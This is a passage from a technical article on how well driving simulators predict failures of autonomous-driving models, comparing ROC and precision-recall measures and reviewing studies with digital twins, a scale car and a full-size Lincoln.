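Unequal numbers of runs cause a subtler problem. In the digital siblings study, a cell that holds more roads has more chances to show a failure, both in the digital twin and in simulation. Suppose each road has a 5% chance of failure on each platform, all results are independent, and half the cells hold two roads while the other half hold ten. About 25% of all cells will show a failure in the digital twin, compared with 34% of cells with a simulated failure. Simulated failures appear to predict failures in the digital twin only because both are more likely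 in cells with more roads.

A team can avoid much of this by labelling a scene as failing only if its measured failure rate exceeds a level that matters to the team, such as 10%. A scene with a true failure probability of 5% would then be labelled as failing about 8% of the time with 20 runs and about 1% of the time with 100 runs, so extra runs make the labels more accurate. Scenes with a true failure probability close to the chosen level will still be labelled more or less at random.

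Another option is to treat every run on the reference platform as a separate item with its scene's simulated probability. Prevalence is then the overall failure rate, and a scene that fails half the time contributes far more failures than one that fails 2% of the time. In the example, a perfect simulator's area would stay close to 0.39 however many runs the team made. As with the Brier score, no simulator could do better on those scenes.

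### Comparison with the ROC curve

The *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) uses the same thresholds but plots recall against the false-alarm rate. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen failing scene has a higher simulated failure probability than a randomly chosen passing one, with ties counting as half. The ten-scene example has 21 such pairs. The simulator ranks 13 correctly and ties four, so the area is 15/21, or 0.71. Random ranking gives an area of 0.5 on average, whatever the prevalence.

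The ROC curve's fixed baseline is convenient, but the curve can hide a large number of false alarms. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a predictor on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. The ROC curve didn't change. At the threshold that found half the positives, false alarms rose from 160 to 1,600, and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. At the lower precision, a team that has to send a driver and a car to every predicted failure would make about three-quarters of those trips for false alarms.

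Two predictors can also have the same ROC area but differ greatly at the top of their rankings. Saito and Rehmsmeier built two predictors with an ROC area of 0.8, one of which gave its highest scores to many more positives than the other. Davis and Goadrich give a more extreme example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives.

| | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
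| Predictor II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

Predictor I ranks over half of the positives near the top. If these were driving scenes, a team that could test only a few on a track would find several failures with predictor I and probably none with predictor II, even though predictor II has the higher ROC area. Davis and Goadrich also prove that if one predictor's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on either plot, the same is true on the other plot, so the areas can give opposite rankings only when the curves cross.

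Biagiola and colleagues chose the precision-recall area because only about 10% to 20% of their cells fail. This is a common argument, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute it. They show that if the threshold is set at each failing scene's score in turn,

ROC area = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (F / share of all scenes above the threshold).

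The extra division gives false alarms more weight at the top of the list, where few scenes are above the threshold. McDermott and colleagues then consider correcting one mistake, a failing item ranked just below a passing one. Swapping the two raises the ROC area by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more if they are near the top.

In the ten-scene example, one possible improvement is to swap the scores of the passing scene at 0.8 and the failing scene at 0.6. Another is to raise the score of the failing scene at zero to 0.1, just above the passing scenes it was tied with.

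| Improvement | Gain in average precision | Gain in ROC area |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the scenes at 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Raise the missed failure from 0 to 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The first improvement saves one wasted track test. The second draws attention to a failure that the simulator gave no sign of. Average precision rises more with the first, and the ROC area rises more with the second. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing between the metrics by how much harm each kind of error does, instead of by prevalence. They favour the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive, as when a drug company picks a few molecules for trials, and the ROC area when missed cases do serious harm, as in cancer screening.

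Simulation can be used to pick scenes for a track, which resembles picking molecules, or as evidence that a car is safe, which is much more like screening. A high area under the precision-recall curve is weak support for the second use.

McDermott and colleagues also found that optimising for precision-recall area can favour groups with a higher prevalence of positives. In a synthetic test with two groups, in which 5% and 1% of items were positive, they repeatedly adjusted the scores and kept the version with the highest area. The ranking improved within the 5% group and, in their more realistic variant, got worse within the 1% group. The effect was milder on real datasets, and mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. A team that tuned its simulator this way on a mixture of sharp bends and pedestrian crossings might make it better at predicting failures in the type of scene where the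 car fails more often, and worse in the other. Calculating the area separately for each type of scene would reveal this.

They mainly object to using the area under the precision-recall curve by default. They searched 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called this area the better measure for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation. Papers that did cite a source most often cited Davis and Goadrich, who argued for looking at the curve but never said its area was better. A study can show both the precision-recall and ROC curves, since they come from the same counts.

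### Uncertainty with few failing scenes

The area under the curve can depend heavily on a single scene. If the top scene in the ten-scene example had passed on the reference platform, average precision would have been 0.27 instead of 0.66. Precision is most sensitive at the top of the list, where it is calculated from only one or two scenes. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) notes that these curves are very jagged even with 10 to 100 positives.

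*Area under the Precision-Recall Curve* (Boyd, Eng and Page) compares several ways to calculate a confidence interval for the area under the curve. One method that worked well converts the area A to ln[A/(1 − A)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√[nA(1 − A)], and converts both results back to areas. Here n is the number of failing scenes, because that number limits how many values recall can take. The table applies the formula to an area of 0.66.

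| Failing scenes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 to 0.95 |
| 12 | 0.37 to 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.47 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.56 to 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.60 to 0.71 |

With three failing scenes, the interval covers most of the possible values. The second row is closer to published research. A study the size of the digital siblings experiment, with 80 cells, would have 12 failing cells if 15% failed, and the area under its curve could easily be off by 0.2. Adding passing scenes doesn't narrow the interval.

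These intervals had good coverage in simulated data with as few as 20 positives. The top row has only three, so its interval is a rough guide. The formula also treats scenes as independent, so the intervals will be too narrow if neighbouring cells tend to fail together.

The bootstrap did worse in these tests. Its 95% intervals contained the true area less than 95% of the time, and came close to 95% only in large samples. Boyd and colleagues explain that each resample contains fewer distinct cases than the original data, which makes the estimated area more biased, and that 20 positives are too few to resample well. They recommend that researchers who still use the bootstrap resample failing and passing scenes separately, so that prevalence stays the same. Comparing two simulators on the same scenes still requires some form of resampling, because this formula handles only one area at a time.

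### Reporting an operating point

In practice a team uses one threshold, known as an *operating point*, but the area under the curve averages over many thresholds that the team would never choose. Suppose 10 of 100 scenes fail on the reference platform. Simulator A gives a high failure probability to seven of those ten scenes and zero to the other 93. Simulator B gives the same high probability to 14 scenes, including all ten that fail, and zero to the other 86.

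| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| ROC area | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Track tests needed to be sure of finding 7 failing scenes | 7 | 11 |
| Track tests needed to be sure of finding all 10 | 100 | 14 |

Simulator A has slightly higher average precision, and it is the right choice for a team that wants a few real failures to study. But a team that needs to find every failure would have to test all 100 scenes if it used simulator A, so the simulator wouldn't reduce the testing. Precision at the required recall shows this difference. At 100% recall, it is 10% for simulator A and 71% for simulator B.

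In Simulator A, three failing scenes have a simulated failure probability of zero. No threshold above zero can catch them, so recall can't exceed 70% unless the team tests every scene. Multiplying the probabilities from two simulators can lower that limit, because the product is zero if either probability is zero. If each simulator independently shows no failures in 20% of the failing scenes, recall can't exceed 64%.

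Multiplying the results from Udacity and BeamNG removes false alarms. In the digital siblings study, the driving model Dave-2, trained on plain images, failed in Udacity on roads with three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.25. It drove them without failing in BeamNG and in the digital twin, so the product was correctly zero. But multiplying would also hide a real failure that Udacity detected and BeamNG missed.

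A useful report would give the threshold, the number of scenes with each of the four outcomes, and the precision and recall. The team should choose the threshold on one set of scenes and measure precision and recall on another, as it should when picking the best of several simulators.

These figures also need confidence intervals. Simulator B's precision of 10 in 14 has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.88. A team might instead use the formula with R and F to calculate precision at a different prevalence. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* shows how errors in R and F affect the result. If the intervals for R and F each have 95% confidence, the resulting interval for precision has only about 90% confidence.

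Recall is often harder to estimate than precision, because only failing scenes provide information about it. Simulator B found all ten failing scenes, but a simulator that catches 74% of failing scenes would do that about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that recall is above 90%, a team would need at least 29 failing scenes, and the simulator would have to catch all of them. If 15% of scenes fail, that takes about 190 scenes on the reference platform.

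## What happened when simulators were used to predict another simulator

In the digital siblings study, Biagiola and colleagues predicted failures in a digital twin of a 1:16 scale car, not in a physical car, so the results don't show how well BeamNG or Udacity predicts failures on a road. To support the twin's realism, they cite an earlier study that found no significant difference between steering angles in the twin and in the physical car, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence of a match, both there and in their own steering-error tests.

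### Results for six driving models

The table gives r and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PRC) for each simulator and for the combined prediction, which multiplies the simulators' failure probabilities. Models marked "restyled" used the photograph-like images in both training and driving.

| Driving model | r, BeamNG | r, Udacity | r, combined | AUC-PRC, BeamNG | AUC-PRC, Udacity | AUC-PRC, combined |
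|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, plain | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Dave-2, restyled | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, restyled | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, restyled | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

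The combination came first for four of the six driving models on each measure, though not for the same four.

The combination predicted only slightly better than BeamNG alone. Averaged over the six models, r was 0.55 for the combination, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity, and AUC-PRC was 0.60, 0.58 and 0.50. Combining the simulators is therefore mainly useful as protection against picking the worse one, since a team without a digital twin has no easy way to find out which is better. However, combining them requires driving every road twice, once in each simulator.

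Every AUC-PRC in the table is well above the chance level, which averages roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The paper doesn't give the share of failing cells for each driving model, or the precision and recall at any threshold, so a reader can't work out how many track tests the predictions would have saved.

### Where the two measures disagree

For two of the driving models trained on restyled images, the predictor with the highest r was not the one with the highest AUC-PRC. For Dave-2, the combination had the highest r and BeamNG had the highest AUC-PRC, but their AUC-PRC values were effectively tied, at 0.403 for BeamNG and 0.398 for the combination. If the grid had 12 failing cells, a change of six percentage points in the precision at one of them would produce that difference.

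Dave-2's r rose from 0.391 to 0.457, probably because multiplying the two simulators' failure probabilities made false alarms smaller. If the car often fails in a cell in BeamNG but rarely in Udacity, multiplying might lower that cell's predicted failure probability from 0.6 to 0.1. If the car never fails in that cell in the twin, the lower prediction tends to raise r. AUC-PRC doesn't change unless the cell also drops below a failing cell in the ranking.

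For Epoch, ranking the predictors by r gave the reverse of their order by AUC-PRC. Udacity had the highest r and the lowest AUC-PRC, while the combination had the lowest r and the highest AUC-PRC.

An example with ten cells shows how this can happen. Suppose that on the reference platform, the car fails in half of its runs in four cells and never fails in the other six. Both simulators give the four failing cells failure probabilities of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Each simulator also gives a probability of 0.5 to a different safe cell.

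| Prediction | r | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Either simulator alone | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Product of the two | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Square root of the product | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Multiplying removes both false alarms, so the ranking becomes perfect. But it also lowers r, because it shrinks the three values of 0.4 to 0.16, while a cell that is no more dangerous has a value of 1.0. Taking the square root undoes this distortion. If the same thing happened with Epoch, the multiplication caused its low r, which would be easy to fix.

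The measures also differ because AUC-PRC reduces the twin's result for each cell to a pass or a fail, and r does not. Telling which of these effects was larger for Epoch would require the results for each cell. A team choosing scenes for a track should give more weight to AUC-PRC here, since the team only needs the order.

### Predicting failures from the distance to the lane centre

Biagiola and colleagues also predicted the twin's failures from how far the car strayed from the lane centre in simulation. They took its greatest distance on each road, scaled it to between 0 and 1, and averaged it over the roads in a cell. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PRC) for these predictions.

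| Driving model | Combined, from failures | Combined, from distance | BeamNG, from distance | Udacity, from distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, plain | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.496 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.742 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.791 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.622 | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.541 |
| Dave-2, restyled | 0.398 | 0.626 | 0.513 | 0.351 |
| Chauffeur, restyled | 0.496 | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.359 |
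| Epoch, restyled | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.608 | 0.715 |

For Chauffeur with plain images, switching from failure counts to distance raised the combination's AUC-PRC from 0.742 to 0.940. Distance helps because it separates cells that all have zero failures.

Suppose 12 of 80 cells fail in the twin, and the car fails in simulation in eight of those 12 and nowhere else. The other four failing cells are tied at zero with 68 safe ones, so average precision is 0.72. If distance ranks those four near the top of the tied group, with only two safe cells ahead of them, average precision rises to 0.95. Chauffeur's improvement is about that large, although the published results don't show whether it happened this way. The 0.940 is also uncertain, since with 12 failing cells its 95% interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.99.

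Using distance improved the combination for three driving models and made it worse for the other three. Averaging may be part of the reason. If the car stays near the lane centre on nine roads, with a scaled distance of 0.2, and leaves the lane on the tenth, with a distance of 1, the cell's average is 0.28. A cell where the distance is 0.4 on every road would rank as more dangerous, even though the car never failed there. A team could avoid this by ranking cells by failure probability first and using distance only to break ties. This would need no extra runs, since simulators generally record the car's position.

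The second simulator added less when the prediction used distance. BeamNG alone had a higher r than the combination for all six driving models, and the same AUC-PRC for three. This would be expected if the car usually strayed further in Udacity, because the combination takes the smaller of the two simulators' values, which would then nearly always be BeamNG's. Epoch with restyled images was an exception, because Udacity had the highest AUC-PRC for that model, though it also had the lowest r (0.389, against 0.554 for BeamNG).

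### Why agreement was weaker with restyled images

With restyled images, the correlation (r) for the combined failure probabilities was lower for all three network designs. AUC-PRC fell from 0.684 to 0.398 for Dave-2 and from 0.742 to 0.496 for Chauffeur, but rose slightly for Epoch.

The models trained on restyled images drove better on random roads in the twin, and this could explain the falls, because r and precision both tend to be lower when failures are rarer. But Epoch, which improved the most (from completing 52% of those roads to 96%), is the only design whose AUC-PRC didn't fall, and Dave-2, which improved the least (from 84% to 96%), had the largest fall.

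Random roads are also a poor guide to the grids, which contain the hard roads that the searches kept. Biagiola and colleagues say the restyled-image model had higher failure probabilities in the twin's grid, the opposite of what the random roads suggest. Both could be true, because the searches ran separately for each driving model, with 150 iterations for plain images and 100 for restyled ones, so the grids contain different roads.

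Rarer failures therefore remain only a possible explanation. Someone could test it by counting each driving model's failing cells in the study's public results. If the plain-image models have more, the next step would be to drop some of their failing cells at random until the shares of failing cells match, then recalculate AUC-PRC.

The restyling is another possible cause. Each simulator had its own restyling network, trained on 5,000 of its images and 5,000 photographs. The researchers chose the version whose output looked best. The network altered every image while the car was driving. If one simulator's network smeared the lane markings on sharp bends, the car would fail there in that simulator but not in the others.

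### Similar failure rates, different failures

Two simulators can produce nearly the same failure rate and still disagree about most of the failures. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, on a system that warns the driver about pedestrians but doesn't brake or steer, so this wasn't a closed-loop test. The researchers kept the scene as simple as they could, with a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right, and searched for dangerous situations in each simulator. A violation was a collision or near miss in which the system had failed to detect the pedestrian.

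The searches in each simulator produced 400 scenarios. Violations made up 57.3% of the PreScan set and 59.0% of the Pro-SiVIC set, but the two sets contained different scenarios. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator.

| Where the search ran | Violations in PreScan | Violations in Pro-SiVIC | Violations in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 116 | 78 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 212 | 236 | 212 |

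Of the violations found in PreScan, 34% also occurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 90% of those found in Pro-SiVIC also occurred in PreScan. The counts give an r of 0.13 for the first set of scenarios and 0.89 for the second, even though the simulators and the warning system were the same. A team that had searched only in Pro-SiVIC would have thought the two simulators almost interchangeable, so anyone reporting how well two simulators agree should state who chose the scenarios and how.

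Of the 151 PreScan violations that didn't repeat in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. The two simulators moved them differently even when given the same starting values. In the other 45, the system detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC.

The violations also seemed to have different causes in the two simulators. Borg and colleagues looked for rules that separated violations from other scenarios. In PreScan, most violations occurred when the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC most depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only pattern common to both was that every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more was a violation. An engineer fixing the warning system would have investigated different conditions first, depending on which simulator they used.

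Borg and colleagues argue that if a system's performance doesn't transfer to another simulator, it is too optimistic to expect it to transfer to the real world. It is sensible to be wary of relying on one simulator for this reason. But a failure that occurs in only one simulator may still occur in the real world, because that simulator may be the more realistic one.

### Searching in several simulators at once

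The digital siblings searches can spend much of their time on roads that are hard in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco) proposes MultiSim, which is meant to avoid this by testing every candidate road in two simulators during the search.

A failure means straying more than 2.2 metres from the lane centre. The search favours roads on which the car strays far from the centre in both simulators, by similar distances. It also favours roads unlike those already found, so that it doesn't return many copies of one failure. It then creates new roads by changing the angles and lengths of road segments, or by swapping parts of two roads, and repeats the process.

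The researchers tested three driving models with each pair of simulators from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. Donkey had served as the digital twin in the earlier study. They reran a sample of the failures five times each in the remaining simulator and called a failure valid if the car failed all five times. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator.

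The 47% comes from an unequal comparison. A failure from a single-simulator search had to repeat in both of the other simulators, while failures from MultiSim and digital siblings had already occurred in two and had to repeat only in the third. If each of two independent checks passed 70% of failures, 49% would pass both. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer, and there the joint search gained five percentage points. For Dave-2, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair did, but also many more invalid ones. A team that can easily rerun failures could filter those out.

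The averages combine pairs with very different results. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for Dave-2 and 98% for ViT, a transformer-based model, but only 26% were valid for TCP, which also receives planned waypoints. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figures were 55% for Dave-2 and 80% for TCP.

The 99% may be so high partly because failures are easy to reproduce in Udacity, the confirming simulator for that pair. The researchers noticed that Udacity's car couldn't steer as sharply as the others, so on a tight enough bend it may leave the lane whatever the driving model does. TCP steers harder in bends than the other two models, which might be why so few of TCP's failures were confirmed in Udacity.

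A control group of equally sharp roads on which the car passed in both BeamNG and Donkey would help. If the car also failed on 90% of those roads in Udacity, a confirmation rate of 99% would mean little. Udacity doesn't produce failures everywhere, because the researchers first drove all three models on 16 gentler roads and none of them failed in any simulator.

The validity rate also resembles precision without recall, because it doesn't count failures that the search missed. MultiSim steers its search away from roads that are dangerous in only one simulator, and some of those roads may be dangerous for a physical car.

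The researchers also trained a classifier to predict when two simulators would disagree, and skipped roads with a predicted chance of disagreement above 70%. For TCP with BeamNG and Donkey, this raised the average number of valid failures per search from 4.1 to 8.3. The predicted disagreements lay mostly between the failing and passing regions of the grid. In many of them, the car probably just crosses the 2.2-metre limit in one simulator and just stays within it in the other. Skipping these roads saves time, but a developer may well want to know about roads the car can barely handle.

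### Simulators can share errors

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure seen in all three simulators is a true defect in the driving model. The main objection is that simulators can share the same error, and comparing them can't reveal it.

Suppose each simulator gives the wrong verdict on 10% of scenes. If the errors are independent, two simulators are both wrong on 1% of scenes, and three are all wrong on 0.1%. But if half of each simulator's errors have a cause that affects every simulator, and the rest are independent, two are both wrong on about 5.3% of scenes, and three are all wrong on about 5.0%.

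The three lane-keeping simulators have much in common. The researchers gave them the same flat road, clean lane markings, green ground and sunny weather so that the same driving model could run in each. Donkey and Udacity were also both built with the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body.

The digital siblings results give some evidence on whether sharing an engine matters. Udacity shares an engine with the Donkey twin and BeamNG doesn't, so if the engine mattered, Udacity should have predicted the twin better. Using failure probabilities, BeamNG did better for five of the six driving models on each measure, so a shared engine was evidently not enough to make Udacity the better predictor. This comparison can't reveal errors common to all three simulators, such as the spotless road.

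The problem is greatest when the reference is the same simulator with different settings. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) looked for settings of a commercial simulator that needed less computation but gave the same pass-or-fail results as the recommended ones. They varied 16 settings, including the number of updates per second and the detail of the camera images, and found failures almost 18 times as fast. This speedup is useful to a team that already trusts the simulator, but an error in how the simulator models the car's brakes, for example, would be present at every setting.

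Matching verdicts can also have different causes. A car might leave the lane at the first bend in BeamNG and at the last bend in Donkey, and the road would still count as a shared failure. Comparing where and how the car failed would catch this. Such comparisons are not the norm. In the mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only 61 of the 235 studies report more than one of four kinds of measure (sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes).

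## What happened when simulation was compared with physical vehicles

Two studies report enough detail to count shared failures, false alarms and missed failures on a physical vehicle. Stocco and colleagues used a 1:16 scale car, and Fremont and colleagues used a full-size Lincoln. In both studies, a scene that failed in simulation was much more likely to fail in reality than one that passed. The small car failed about 91% of the time after a simulated failure and 30% of the time after a simulated pass. For the Lincoln, the figures were 63% and 7%. Both simulators missed some failures, and the scenes in both studies were far from ordinary driving.

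### A small car with altered camera images

Stocco and colleagues copied an 11-metre indoor track into a simulator and matched the simulated camera to the one on their car. They trained three network designs, Dave-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, to follow the middle of the road. The digital siblings study later used the same three designs. Each design drove 50 laps in the simulator and 50 on the physical track without leaving the road, so there were no failures to compare.

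To cause failures, the researchers altered the camera images during driving with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each. The fog was a digital effect laid over the image, both in the simulator and on the physical car, so the study doesn't show how the networks would cope with real fog. Testing every combination on three network designs gave 285 settings, each run for one lap in simulation and one on the physical car. Another 36 pairs of laps used images designed to fool the networks, bringing the total to 642 laps.

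| Type of corruption | Settings | Failures in simulation | Failures on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 285 | 197 | 206 |

The overall failure rates were 69% in simulation and 72% on the car. These totals were close because the simulator's errors nearly cancelled out. It produced too few failures for blur and for changes in brightness, contrast and colour, and slightly too many for the other three types. Comparing only the totals would therefore make the simulator look more accurate than it was.

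The researchers also gave each lap a severity score from 0 (a pass) to 15. The score is higher if the car leaves the road early in the lap or never gets back on it. The two platforms had equal scores in 165 settings (58%). The physical car did worse in 76 (27%) and the simulated car in 44 (15%).

Two laps can both fail and still have different severity scores, so the platforms agreed on pass or fail more than 58% of the time. The paper doesn't directly report how often each of the four pass/fail combinations occurred, but its tables allow a close estimate.

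| | Fails on the car | Passes on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 179 | 18 |
| Passes in simulation | 27 | 61 |

These counts give a precision of 91%, a recall of 87% and a correlation (r) of 0.62. The counts could be off by a few, because one of the paper's tables has 88 settings that passed in simulation and another has 86.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because failures were so common. Predicting that the car would fail in every setting would have had a precision of 72% and a recall of 100%. A slightly better rule, which also needs no simulator, is to predict a failure for everything except lower image quality. It has a precision of 82%, a recall of 95% and an r of 0.48. This rule was chosen with the results already known, and the simulator still has the higher r, so the simulator did add information, though less than its precision of 91% suggests.

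The simulator also predicted failure in 18 of the 79 settings that the car handled, a false-alarm rate of 23%. If the car failed in 1% of real scenes, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of only about 4%.

### Why the two platforms disagreed

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in training or from chance, rather than from the simulator's realism. Stocco and colleagues trained each design twice, once on 30 laps that a person drove in the simulator and once on 30 laps that a person drove on the physical track. Each pair of test laps therefore compares two networks with the same design but different training images, which could explain why one passes and the other fails. Chance could also explain it, since each setting had only one lap per platform. Repeating some of the settings would have shown how often the result changes on the same platform.

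Failures were more severe on the physical car than in simulation. The physical car left the road and never returned in 191 of its 206 failures, compared with 152 of 197 in simulation. In the remaining failures, 15 physical and 45 simulated, the car left the road only briefly.

This may partly reflect how the researchers measured the car's position. The neural network that estimated it had an average error of 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide. But they trained and checked the network on positions between the road's edges, and the limit for a failure is just outside this range. The network may therefore have missed some times when the car briefly crossed that limit, in which case the physical car failed more than 206 times. A physical car may also have more trouble getting back on the road.

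On laps with unaltered images, the networks' steering commands did not differ significantly between the platforms for any of the three designs, but the cars' distances from the centre of the road did for all three. The physical car's path was less smooth, with more frequent corrections. The digital siblings study cited the steering result, but the position result is more relevant to whether a car leaves its lane.

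### Images designed to fool the driving model

The other 36 pairs used *adversarial* images. The researchers calculated a faint pattern that would push a network's steering to the left or right, and added it to every camera image or only to those near a bend. This time, the simulator overstated how badly the networks would drive the physical vehicle.

| Driving model | Settings | Failures in simulation | Failures on the car |
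|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Chauffeur | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Epoch | 12 | 12 | 10 |

These counts imply 22 shared failures, 10 false alarms, 4 shared passes and no missed failures. Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone.

The simulator's 100% recall doesn't show that simulation catches every physical failure, because recall could hardly have been lower in this experiment. Dave-2 and Epoch failed every simulated lap, so the simulator couldn't have missed a failure by either model. Chauffeur never failed on the physical car, so there was no failure to miss. There could still be attacks that work on a physical car but not in simulation, and this experiment was unlikely to find them.

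The pooled correlation (r = 0.44 over all 36 settings) is also misleading. No correlation can be calculated for any of the three driving models separately, because each had the same result in all 12 of its settings on at least one platform. The 0.44 therefore comes entirely from differences between driving models and can't be used to predict which attacks would make a particular model fail.

### Using uncertainty to find missed failures

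Of the 86 settings that passed in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues looked in the simulator's data for a warning sign that would help a team decide which simulated passes to distrust.

The most useful sign was *predictive uncertainty*. The researchers ran each camera image through the network 64 times, switching off a random part of it each time, and measured how much the steering angle varied. They then considered limiting the tests on the car to settings with uncertainty above the median.

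| Driving model | Simulated passes | Failures on the car | Settings selected | Failures among those selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 37 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 78% | 88% |
| Chauffeur | 30 | 8 | 15 | 6 | 40% | 75% |
| Epoch | 19 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11% | 100% |
| All | 86 | 25 | 42 | 21 | 50% | 84% |

Picking 42 of the 86 settings at random would have found about 12 failures, so finding 21 is a real improvement. Two thirds of those failures came from Dave-2. With only 25 failures in total, the 95% interval for recall is about 65% to 94%. The researchers had also tried the car's distance from the centre of the road, which didn't work. Because uncertainty was the better of two candidates, its recall may be slightly too high.

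The paper reports 5% missed severe failures, which is 4 of all 86 settings. Those 4 are 16% of the 25 failures and 9% of the 44 settings that the team skipped. In all four, the car left the road and did not recover. The time saved is also unclear. The paper puts it at about 13 hours, but skipping 44 tests at its own figure of five minutes each would save less than four hours.

### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

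Fremont and colleagues avoided the problem of separate networks by running the same driving software, Apollo 3.5, in the simulator and in the Lincoln. The car turned right at a junction while a dummy on a motorized platform started to cross, stopped partway and then continued. The researchers varied when the dummy started, how far it travelled before stopping and how long it stopped.

They chose seven test cases for the track. In the table, F cases broke the 2.5-metre distance rule in simulation. M cases passed, but similar cases had failed. S cases passed and so did similar ones.

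| Test case | Closest approach in simulation (metres) | Closest approach in each track run (metres) | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
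| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The F cases broke the rule in five of eight track runs, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. The other cases broke it in one of 15 runs. If all 23 runs were independent, the probability of five or more of the six failures falling in the F runs by chance would be 0.9%. Runs of the same test case are not independent, so it is fairer to treat each case as one observation. The two F cases had the two highest failure rates on the track, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time (one in 21). This is reasonable but thin evidence that the simulator can pick out dangerous cases.

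The missed failure, in M3, is the most worrying result. The car came within 5.85 metres of the dummy in simulation, but within 1.94 metres on the track. Only one of the seven cases had a larger distance in simulation, so a team ranking them by that distance would have put M3 second to last for track testing. The researchers still classed M3 as marginal because cases with similar timings had failed, so simulating those cases gave a better warning than M3's own simulated distance.

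The distances also show how much r depends on the choice of scenes. The simulated distance and the average distance on the track have an r of 0.68 across all seven cases, but −0.51 across the five that passed in simulation. Neither value is reliable with so few cases, but the simulator did better at separating the F cases from the rest than at ranking the rest.

### Why the Lincoln's runs varied

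The closest approach in M2's track runs ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, although the runs were meant to be identical. Some of the variation came from the test equipment. A team member started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so the timing differed from run to run.

The researchers tried to remove this source of error by working out the actual timings of several track runs from recordings, then simulating each run five more times with those timings. For the four runs with accurate position data, they used a metric combining metres and seconds to measure the largest deviation between two paths. The physical car's path differed from the new simulations by about 5 to 11 units on average, while repeats of the same simulation differed from each other by about 1 to 4, so better timing was not enough to make the simulator match the track. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the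 real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model a slight uphill slope.

The six failures on the track had three apparent causes. The researchers attribute four to planning, because the software kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and driving on. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The two failures in test case F1 had different causes.

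A developer who fixed the planning problem might therefore see F1 pass in simulation while the detection problem remained. The paper doesn't give causes for the simulated failures, so it is unclear how many of the five shared failures had the same cause in simulation and on the physical vehicle.

### Simulators built from recordings of real streets

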